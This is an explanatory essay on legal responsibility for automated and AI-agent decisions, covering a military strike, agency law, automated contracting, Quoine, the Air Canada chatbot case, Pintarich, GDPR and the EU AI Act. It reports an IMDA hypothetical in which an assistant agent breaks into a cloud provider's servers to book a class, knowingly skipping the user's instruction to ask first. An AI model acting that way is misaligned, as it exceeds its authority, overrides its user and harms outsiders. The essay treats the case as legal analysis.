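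*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets included alerts about information that needed checking. Commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated intelligence on mobile and more threatening sites first, leaving fixed sites like the school largely unverified. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but it can miss a building that has since become a school.

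Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a first assessment indicated within a week that the US was responsible. In March, a US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed to the Washington Post that the military's initial investigation also indicated US responsibility (article also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior official said that the United States "does not target civilians", and President Trump said that nobody might ever be able to say what happened.

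The US military has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target before an attack. Its Central Command, which carried out the strike, vetted targets before the war, but the Pentagon has not published what that involved for the school. Analysts can also compare old and new satellite images of a site, but it is unclear whether anyone requested this, according to military experts cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

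Maven's part in the error is also in dispute. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts can all be true if the staff relied on the software for a check that nobody had assigned to it. They are harder to reconcile with CNN's report that the commanders received warnings and chose to ignore them.

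It is also unclear whether another routine review would have saved the school. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. According to the Los Angeles Times, even a full check might not have led anyone to question the site.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In October, the Pentagon had still not published its own report, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans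 to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Warning signs

Four warning signs recur across these cases, although no single case clearly shows all four. An auditor can look for each sign in ordinary records. Finding one is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a fault. These cases became public because something had gone wrong or seemed to have, so we cannot tell from them how often the same signs appear in organisations whose decisions are sound.

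An organisation may record more decisions than its reviewers had time to make. The Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. Eight hours of review every weekday would have allowed just under ten seconds per claim. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken about 10,000 hours, or 31 doctors working full-time for the two months. To check for this, an auditor needs only the number of decisions, the reviewers' working hours and a realistic time for one careful review. That time depends on the decision, since ten seconds may be enough to see that a car is standing still but not to read a patient's file.

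An approval may be older than the facts it depends on. At Minab, the walls had been built by about 2017, an analyst noticed changes in 2019 and the missiles struck in 2026. The date of the newest evidence a reviewer examined is more useful than the date of the last review, which would have been misleading at Minab because people had reviewed the building without correcting its classification. In the hypothetical invoice case, the permission rule was older than the supplier's new bank account, and comparing the two dates would have been enough to hold the £22,000 payment until someone checked it.

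Appeals that nearly always succeed suggest that the original decision was wrong, but an overall success rate can hide this. Suppose a company handles 10,000 appeals a year and 30% succeed. Adding 215 appeals about one cartoon, of which 211 succeed, raises the overall rate only to 31.4%, which is too small a change to notice. The problem becomes obvious only when the company groups appeals by the rule or stored decision that caused them and sees that 98% of the cartoon appeals succeeded.

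A lack of appeals doesn't show that decisions were correct. Cigna expected 95% of patients to accept a refusal, perhaps because many would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it. The people killed in Minab had no chance to object. Where appeals are rare or impossible, an organisation has to check a sample of its decisions to learn how many are wrong.

Comparing the signatures on Baltimore's tickets with the police department's staff records would have revealed the problem on the first ticket signed in Fowler's name after his death, which he could not have reviewed. The same comparison would have found nothing wrong at Cigna, where the doctors were employed and entitled to sign. An auditor there would have had to check whether the signer had opened the patient's file. A similar check would have missed the error in Doty's speeding ticket if the officer had opened the images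 before signing. To find that error, someone had to look at the images again and notice that the car was not moving.

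## When an earlier approval binds the person or company that gave it

A company does not undo a decision by showing that nobody reviewed it. It may still have to pay the bill, honour the contract or compensate someone it harmed. Most of the principles come from the law of agency, which lawyers developed for human representatives long before computers. Later they added rules for contracts that software makes.

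### What a human representative may do

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as a buyer who orders stock for a shop. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which summarizes judge-made law but is not itself binding. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees.

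A legal agent has actual authority to take an action if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to, based on what she has said or done (§2.01). She need not have foreseen the action, and her private intentions don't matter if he understood her reasonably. But the test applies when he acts, so having understood her correctly a year ago is not enough.

An instruction also gives authority to do what it implies. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a free textbook, gives the example of someone asked to repair a set of brakes. He needs no separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but he can't open a research laboratory to invent better brakes.

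Suppose the finance manager in the invoice case had told a human bookkeeper, "Always pay this supplier." The bookkeeper could reasonably have paid the 39 similar invoices, but he should have telephoned her when asked to pay £22,000 to a different bank account. Under §3.09, a legal agent's authority ends when new circumstances should lead him to reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. His authority would end even if the manager had not withdrawn her instruction and did not know about the new account.

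The Restatement also covers advance consent, which resembles a standing approval. A legal agent must normally avoid conflicts of interest, such as taking a commission from a supplier. Under §8.06, the principal can consent to a conflict for one transaction or for a specified type of transaction. Consent to a type is valid only if such transactions could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The legal agent must also have dealt fairly and disclosed the facts that would affect the principal's judgment. Section 8.06 concerns loyalty, not payments, but these two conditions are a good test of any standing approval. The manager's click would do badly on both, because nobody told her that the approval rule ignored bank accounts, and a payment to a new account was not routine.

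Outsiders usually can't see what a principal has told her legal agent, so the law protects their reasonable beliefs as well. A legal agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believes.

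Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If a shop dismisses its buyer on Monday and he orders the usual stock on Tuesday, the shop may have to pay a wholesaler who had no reason to know of the dismissal. Under §3.11, his apparent authority ends only when the wholesaler can no longer reasonably believe that he still acts for the shop. Likewise, the shop can enforce a secret spending limit against its buyer, but not against a wholesaler who never heard of it.

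Under the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, this authority can never arise solely from the representative's own acts. But the principal can be liable for staying silent. If she knows that an outsider wrongly believes someone acts for her and might rely on that belief, §2.05 requires her to take reasonable steps to correct it.

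A principal may also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* explains that ratification makes her liable on a contract even if her representative had no authority to sign it. Under §4.06 of the Restatement, however, ratification does not bind someone who lacked knowledge of the material facts and was unaware that she lacked it.

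Suppose the finance manager signs a month-end list that shows the supplier's name and 40 amounts. She knows about the £22,000 but not about the new bank account, so her signature should not count as ratifying the change. Her position is weaker if she knows the list leaves out important details and signs it anyway.

### Why software is not a legal agent

These rules do not apply directly to an AI agent, because only a person or an organisation with legal personality can be a legal agent. Powell notes in a law review article on AI and legal personhood that the Restatement treats a computer program as a mere instrument of the person using it. A program cannot legally agree to act for someone, owe that person a duty or pay damages.

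This can leave a company worse off than if it had employed a person. When a bookkeeper acts with neither actual nor apparent authority, the company can disown his acts. A program is not a separate person, so the law treats its acts as the company's own unless some other rule releases the company.

The company also loses the bookkeeper's judgment. Section 3.09 is useful because a person can notice that circumstances have changed and stop. The permission rule for the supplier contained only a name, so the software would continue as long as the name matched.

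The comparison with a human representative is still useful to designers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares implied authority with the familiar AI problem of making a system fill gaps in an instruction as its user would want. Asking what a reasonable bookkeeper would have believed at the time of payment shows which facts a permission rule should check. For the supplier, these would include the amount and the account.

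*AI Agents and the Law* also argues that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and the interests of outsiders. A shopping agent might stay within its user's budget but favour sellers who pay commission to the agent's maker. Every purchase would fall within the scope of the user's approval, so checking scope would not reveal the problem. A human buyer who secretly took those commissions would be breaking a duty to the user.

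### Contracts that no person reads

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted. Section 14, which Minnesota's version reproduces in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. If a car maker's computer orders parts when stock runs low and a supplier's computer confirms the order, the two companies have a contract even though nobody at either has read it.

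A person can also make a contract by interacting with a program, for example by taking a step that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will cause the program to complete the deal.

Section 14 removes only the objection that no human looked at the contract. Ordinary contract law governs the terms, so a company can still argue fraud or mistake. The Act's drafters regarded a program as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. They assumed that programs would stay within preset limits, but they foresaw that software might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt the definition if it did.

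The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 5 resembles section 14. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act a program's output is. If they have not, it is the act of the person who used the system to produce that output.

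UNCITRAL (2025) lists facts that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known about the particular operation, and she cannot escape attribution only because the result was unexpected. Attribution establishes only that the act was hers and not the machine's. Other law determines whether she is liable for the consequences. She may also have a claim against the company that supplied the system.

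UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. However, Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the other party from relying on an action by the system if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

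For example, suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 4,000 office chairs instead of 40. The company has 35 employees and has never bought more than ten chairs at once. If a salesperson sees the order and accepts it, the buyer has a good argument that the salesperson should have known something was wrong. If the seller's software accepts it automatically, nobody at the seller knew of the order at the time. A court would have to decide what the seller should have known, and might ask whether a reasonable seller would have checked such an order against the customer's history.

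Article 8 covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce surprising results. It doesn't cover a person's own typing mistake, for which UNCITRAL has a separate rule. The European Law Institute is considering standard business contract terms that build on the Model Law. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft by the project's two reporters, which the institute has not yet approved.

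### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The central dispute in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was whether a court should protect a company from the consequences of its own software. B2C2 was a trading firm whose software bought and sold cryptocurrencies on an exchange that Quoine operated. The software calculated its prices from other traders' orders. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders.

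In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make related changes to its own trading program, which supplied most of the orders on the exchange. Those orders stopped, and the exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback rather than the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

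In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, and a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld that result.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 should not be allowed to profit from it. The majority answered that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Even a mistake about a term would have made the trades void only if B2C2 had known about it. Since nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, the judges looked at what Boonen had known.

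They asked whether he had known, or should have known, when he wrote the program that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

The majority also thought it artificial to ask what the parties would have agreed face to face, because the parties had chosen to trade through software without bargaining for a right to review the results. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that the contract gave it no right to cancel them unilaterally.

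Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed the trades to be reversed. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen had answered that question the next morning in an email to Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance saw no sign that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else, apart from the loss of a windfall that might be worth millions of dollars.

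The majority's approach gives businesses more certainty, because a trade stands even if it later looks unreasonable. Mance's approach is fairer when both sides would recognise the error at once, but it leaves a court to decide afterwards which prices are too strange to enforce. Article 8 might not have settled the dispute, because although few people would have expected to pay 250 times the market price, the judges disagreed about whether to judge B2C2's knowledge by what it could have known before the trades or by what was obvious the next morning.

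In the majority's view, the relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is formed. If Boonen had discovered the breakdown the day before the trades and left his software running to profit from it, the court could have taken that into account. A person who learns that her standing approval is producing mistakes therefore cannot rely on having been innocent when she gave it.

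B2C2's program always produced the same output from the same input, so its programmer's intentions were a reasonable guide to what it would do. An AI agent may choose something that neither its maker nor its user considered. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), leaves open whether *Quoine* applies to such systems. If courts looked only for a human intention behind each act, a company could avoid responsibility by pointing out that its agent had behaved unexpectedly.

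### An airline's chatbot

Air Canada made a similar argument. In 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral and asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot was wrong, and the airline refused him the discount.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure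 that its chatbot was accurate.

Approving the chatbot and putting it on its website was enough to make Air Canada responsible for the answer the chatbot gave Moffatt, even though nobody at the airline had approved that answer. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental extension of earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools.

The decision rested on negligence and came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. It therefore does not prove that companies must answer for whatever their AI systems do, although it is often cited as proof. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless and that he had lost money by relying on the information. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

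### Who should bear the cost of a surprise

There is a strong case for holding the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, responsible for what the system does. The deployer chose the system, decided how much freedom to give it and expected to benefit. Outsiders can't inspect the system's settings or find out what the deployer's managers approved. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. They would require the organisation to set the limits of the agent's authority in advance, and a check by someone who lacks the information, power or time to prevent harm would not count as human review.

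An AI agent's unpredictability does not necessarily excuse the company that uses it. In negligence law, a defendant generally needs to have foreseen the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company whose trading agent causes financial losses by stealing from other users' accounts. Even if the company did not foresee the theft, it could have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial loss. Some members of the working group behind the paper went further and suggested that those who use AI agents may have accepted the risk of unexpected behavior, since everyone knows it happens.

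That reasoning could make a deployer liable for almost anything. Other members of the group wanted the type of harm defined before calling it foreseeable. The case for relief is strongest when the other party recognised the error and would gain a windfall, as Mance believed B2C2 would. It is much weaker against an injured outsider, who gained nothing and had no chance to notice the error.

IMDA tested these ideas on a hypothetical case in which Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive or with serious consequences, unless she has clearly instructed otherwise. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her personal details, but the cloud provider that stores them is down for maintenance. It concludes that Alice is asleep and that the class may fill up, so it breaks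 into the provider's servers. The break-in costs the provider money and exposes other customers' data to identity thieves.

Alice approved a class booking and specifically reserved serious decisions for herself, so it would be hard to say that her approval covered a break-in. But the provider and its customers still need to know who will compensate them, and they cannot learn that from a finding that Alice never authorised the act.

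Under negligence law, the victims would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it. The working group looked at what each party controlled. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. Company Y could have tested the whole system and built in controls for human approval. Alice gave clear instructions and could also have watched the agent work. The group questioned how closely an ordinary user should be expected to watch, since constant supervision would defeat the purpose of an assistant.

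Company Y's terms stated that users remained responsible for anything the agent did. Such a disclaimer may limit Y's duty, but if every company in the chain used one, the least powerful party would bear all the losses. Alice's contract with Y also wouldn't prevent the cloud provider from suing Y, because a contract normally binds only the parties to it.

Proving fault would be difficult. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should consult Alice but would not, yet such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Everyone may also have taken reasonable care, in which case negligence law might leave the victims of the break-in with nothing.

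Strict liability would avoid this by making one or more companies pay without proof of fault. One company could compensate the victims first and then recover shares from the others. Critics in the group objected that the sums could be unlimited, that users might become careless, and that companies would be treated the same whether or not they tested their agents well. A compromise would apply strict liability only to high-risk uses or consumer products, or cap the amount.

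Most of the working group thought existing law could handle many cases, though they expected consumers to have serious trouble proving their cases. IMDA's discussion paper makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026). The European Union has already chosen to extend strict liability through its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers damage from defective AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

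Deployers need to prepare for a dispute before the law is settled. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the deputy chief executive of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, says they should be able to show that they acted as a sensible business would have. A contract can also decide some cases in advance. IMDA suggests that a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel them within the week. Quoine's reversals might have stood if its contract had contained a valid clause of this kind.

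### When money has left an account

Whether a company owes money is a separate question from whether its bank was entitled to send it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not cover most bank payments, which fall under other laws.

For American consumers, the main law is Regulation E, which limits their losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone her card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised, even those that exceed what she allowed, until she tells the bank that they no longer are. If she lends a friend her cash card to withdraw $50 and he takes $300, she bears the whole loss. If a thief had stolen the card and made the same withdrawal, the bank would have to treat it as unauthorised.

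This definition is decades older than AI agents, and the exception for shared access refers to a "person". A consumer who gave an AI agent her bank login could argue that the exception doesn't apply, because software is not a person. The bank could reply that the agent was her tool, so she made the transfer herself, or that the company running the agent was the person to whom she gave access. If a court accepted either reply, she would be responsible for a transfer that went beyond her instructions. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept, so consumers should not count on a refund. A consumer who stops using such an agent should also tell her bank, which won't know that she has deleted a permission rule.

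Regulation E protects only accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. Many American business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a bank and a business have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss even from an unauthorised order. An AI agent using the company's real credentials will usually pass that procedure. Payment codes tied to one amount and payee, or spending mandates with set limits, would let the bank check more than whether the login is valid.

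### The £22,000 payment

When the finance manager clicked "always allow", she was acting for her company, which is a customer of both the supplier and the bank, so the company would normally bear the legal consequences instead of her. If the company had allowed her to approve payments only up to £10,000, she had no actual authority to approve £22,000 and could not give the software that authority. Her company might then hold her responsible, but the supplier and the bank might not have known about her limit.

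Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the payment would almost certainly count as the company's act. The company deployed the agent, controlled its settings and used it to pay its own bills. It would not matter that nobody expected the last payment. What the company could recover would depend on who received the money and why.

The supplier may have changed banks and sent a correct invoice for a larger order. In that case, the payment settled a real debt and the company lost nothing, although with such a weak permission rule it was lucky.

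If the supplier charged £22,000 for goods that the company never ordered, the company has a good claim to get the money back. The majority in *Quoine* rejected a similar claim because valid contracts entitled B2C2 to its bitcoin, but a supplier with no contract for the goods can't make that argument. The supplier would have a stronger case if the company's agent had also placed the order, since section 14 and Article 5 allow software to make a binding contract. The company would then need to rely on mistake or, where a country has enacted it, Article 8.

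The company would find it hard to rely on Article 8. It would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the agent's action, but the manager had set no maximum, and £22,000 was only five and a half times the invoice she read. The company would also have to show that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was unexpected. A supplier who received a plausible order from a regular customer would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

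In the worst case, the new account belonged to a stranger. The company would normally still owe the supplier for any genuine invoice, because paying someone else does not usually settle a debt. It could sue the stranger to recover the money, if it could find him and he still had it. Its claim against the bank would probably be weak, since the order came from the company's own system with valid credentials.

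The company could still try to recover the loss from the maker of the AI agent, arguing that the "always allow" button gave no warning that later payments could be for any amount and go to any account. The maker would probably point to its terms of use and to the company's failure to set limits. A court applying negligence law would have to decide which of them should have prevented the loss, and might divide it between them.

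The company's position would be worse if someone there had known about the new account before the payment. Suppose an accounts clerk received a letter about it on Monday and wondered whether it was genuine but did nothing, and the agent paid on Friday. The company could no longer easily claim that the payment was a surprise, and the other side would have evidence that the company had four days to suspend the rule.

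## Decisions that the law says a person must make

A company may owe money because of a payment nobody reviewed. Public bodies and health insurers face a further problem, because statutes often give powers to a particular kind of person, such as a tax official or a doctor. If software produces the result, the decision may be unlawful or may not count as a decision at all.

Some statutes treat a computer's output as an official's decision, whether or not the official saw it. Others take the opposite approach and require a person to take part in the individual case, or at least to be available afterwards.

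### When a computer's output counts as an official's decision

British law gives most social security decisions to a government minister, the Secretary of State. No minister could consider millions of claims, so officials decide them in the minister's name. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* also allows a decision "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section covers universal credit, state pensions, child support and several other payments.

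Section 2 requires an officer to be responsible for running the computer, but she does not have to know about the claim. If officials approve a rule that ends a benefit when a claimant's savings pass a fixed limit, and a program applies it to 3,000 people overnight, Section 2 would treat all 3,000 results as valid decisions because approving the rule beforehand is enough.

Section 2 sets out who may decide, but other rules of public law still apply. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* warns that a lack of human oversight may amount to unlawful delegation or to "fettering", which means applying a policy so rigidly that nobody considers an exception. A savings limit leaves little room for exceptions, but if the law allows an official to waive a debt when repaying it would cause hardship, a program that never does so removes a choice Parliament wanted someone to make.

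The people who write the rule also have duties. British public authorities must have due regard to equality, and Counsel points out that the government will struggle to show that it did unless it considered equality when it designed the algorithm. An official who carefully reviews one claim cannot make up for that omission.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, told the law reform charity JUSTICE that it automates only processing steps that follow rules, and that these do not replace the Secretary of State's decisions (JUSTICE, *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*). But there can be little difference between a processing step and a decision. If a program has already calculated that a claimant's savings are over the limit, the official who receives the result has almost nothing left to decide.

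Australia has similar statutes. Section 66 of its Business Names Registration Act 2011 allows a computer program to make decisions that are treated as those of a government agency. Such provisions cover particular schemes, and a dispute over a tax bill shows what can happen when none applies.

### A tax letter that its sender had not read

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to an official named Celantano, who discussed it with both men and agreed that Pintarich would pay a lump sum while the office considered the request.

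Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter and sent it from another location. The letter accepted payment of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and said this "payout figure" included interest. The amount was about A$318,000 less than the full debt. Celantano had not read the letter and later could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it.

Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power in 2014 to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

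The three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed that the letter naturally meant what Pintarich thought it meant, but disagreed about whether it was a decision. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter met only the second requirement. Celantano had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest and had reached no conclusion about it, so Pintarich lost.

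Duncan Kerr, the dissenting judge, would have decided the matter from the outside, by asking whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. Celantano's letter passed it because he had real authority, was handling the request assigned to him, and had meant to send a letter. Kerr compared the case to that of an official who dictates a letter, gets back a version with an error and signs it without checking. That official could not later claim that he had made no decision.

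Kerr also thought the requirement of a mental process was becoming outdated, since Australian departments already relied on software to make decisions in bulk. The majority had accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, because officials and automated systems increasingly produce decisions together. He added that the unfairness might extend to the bank, which had relied on the letter when it lent money.

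One argument for the majority's approach is that an agency should not automatically lose A$318,000 of public money because of a typing error. But Kerr noted that the law already has ways to correct mistaken decisions, and the tax office had chosen not to argue that this decision was mistaken. The majority's approach instead lets an agency escape a decision in someone's favour by proving that its own official paid little attention to it.

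*Pintarich* does not directly settle whether approving a rule beforehand would count as the mental process, because nobody had approved a rule about cancelling interest. The majority asked whether anyone had reached a conclusion on this taxpayer's request, which suggests that a general rule would not be enough. The wording of the tax statute also suggests this. On most grounds for cancelling interest, the official must be satisfied about why the person paid late and what he did about it, and those facts differ between taxpayers. An agency that wants software to make such decisions would be safer with a statute like section 66.

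People could also use the same reasoning against the government. If a program sends out a penalty that no official considered, and no statute deems it to be a decision, the recipient could argue that nobody lawfully imposed it.

Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal. The tax office later said the judgment was consistent with earlier law, a position that Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* calls "troubling". In November 2024, the Australian government began consulting on a general legal framework for automated decisions, following the Robodebt scandal, in which an automated scheme issued unlawful debts to welfare recipients.

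### A right to have a person involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. Article 22 does not cover a payment to a company, because the GDPR protects individuals.

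A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if people approved the rule behind it beforehand. Suppose a bank's directors vote to refuse every applicant with a score below 500, and a program then refuses a woman who scored 480. The directors chose the threshold, but no person took part in the decision about her. Adding an employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal would not change this. Under guidance from European data protection regulators, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

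Article 22 does allow an organisation to make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The bank could therefore use its approved threshold to decide routine applications automatically, if it can justify the automation and someone with real power to reverse a refusal is available when an applicant objects.

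In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it just supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions.

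The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to answer the loan applicant fully, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a person make the final decision, if that person nearly always follows the software's result.

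*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) criticises end-of-process review more broadly. Santoro argues that the important choices, such as what a system should optimise and which data it may use, are fixed long before anyone sees an output, so an official who approves each result may not see them. He wants governments to set limits before a system goes into use, including thresholds at which a person must step in.

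His main example is a hypothetical city, so it cannot show how often this happens, but his point about timing is sound. Someone reviewing the woman's loan application might discover that the bank has confused her with another customer, but probably would not discover that the formula undervalues everyone who has recently moved house, because that requires comparing many applicants. Reviewing individual cases uncovers different mistakes from reviewing the rule, so an organisation needs to do both.

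Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most automated decisions with significant effects without a special justification such as consent. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Whenever organisations make significant automated decisions, they must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

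The Act defines a solely automated decision as one taken with no "meaningful human involvement". The bank directors' approval of the threshold would still not count as involvement in the woman's case. But in Britain the bank would usually not need to involve a person before the refusal, as long as she had a working way to reach one afterwards. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the definition may change without a new Act.

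### Oversight while the system is running

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used for credit, recruitment and public benefits as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, disregard its output and stop it.

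Article 14 does not generally require a person to see each decision. A benefits office could comply by having trained staff watch for unusual patterns, examine selected cases and halt the system if something goes wrong. It would not comply if it approved the system in January and left it alone until December, because oversight has to continue while the system is in use. An organisation can therefore carry an approval forward only while someone supervises the results.

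The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, and earlier approval of the system cannot replace these checks. EU or national law can exempt policing and border control where the requirement would be disproportionate.

The AI Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. An organisation should confirm which date applies to its system before relying on either timetable.

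### Doctors and refusals of care

Some American states require a person to make, and not just oversee, an insurer's decision to refuse payment for treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

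Under such a law, an insurer could not defend a refusal by showing that its doctors had approved a list of which tests suit which illnesses, because the list contains nothing about the patient. The requirement is aimed at practices like the batch refusals reported at Cigna.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The director can still consult software, but signing whatever it recommends would break the law even if every recommendation were correct.

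Both statutes apply to refusals and leave insurers free to approve claims automatically. That is sensible, since a patient has no reason to complain about a quick approval. But the statutes leave gaps. For example, software can still refuse claims from thousands of patients because their policy excludes a type of treatment, since those refusals don't depend on medical necessity.

A requirement of individual review is also hard to enforce because, as at Cigna, a signature alone is little evidence that a doctor reviewed the case. An inspector could ask how often the doctor disagreed with the software. A doctor may agree with 5,000 recommendations in a row because the software is excellent, but the insurer should be able to produce some evidence that the doctor was exercising judgement.

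### One employee's judgement about a stranger's file
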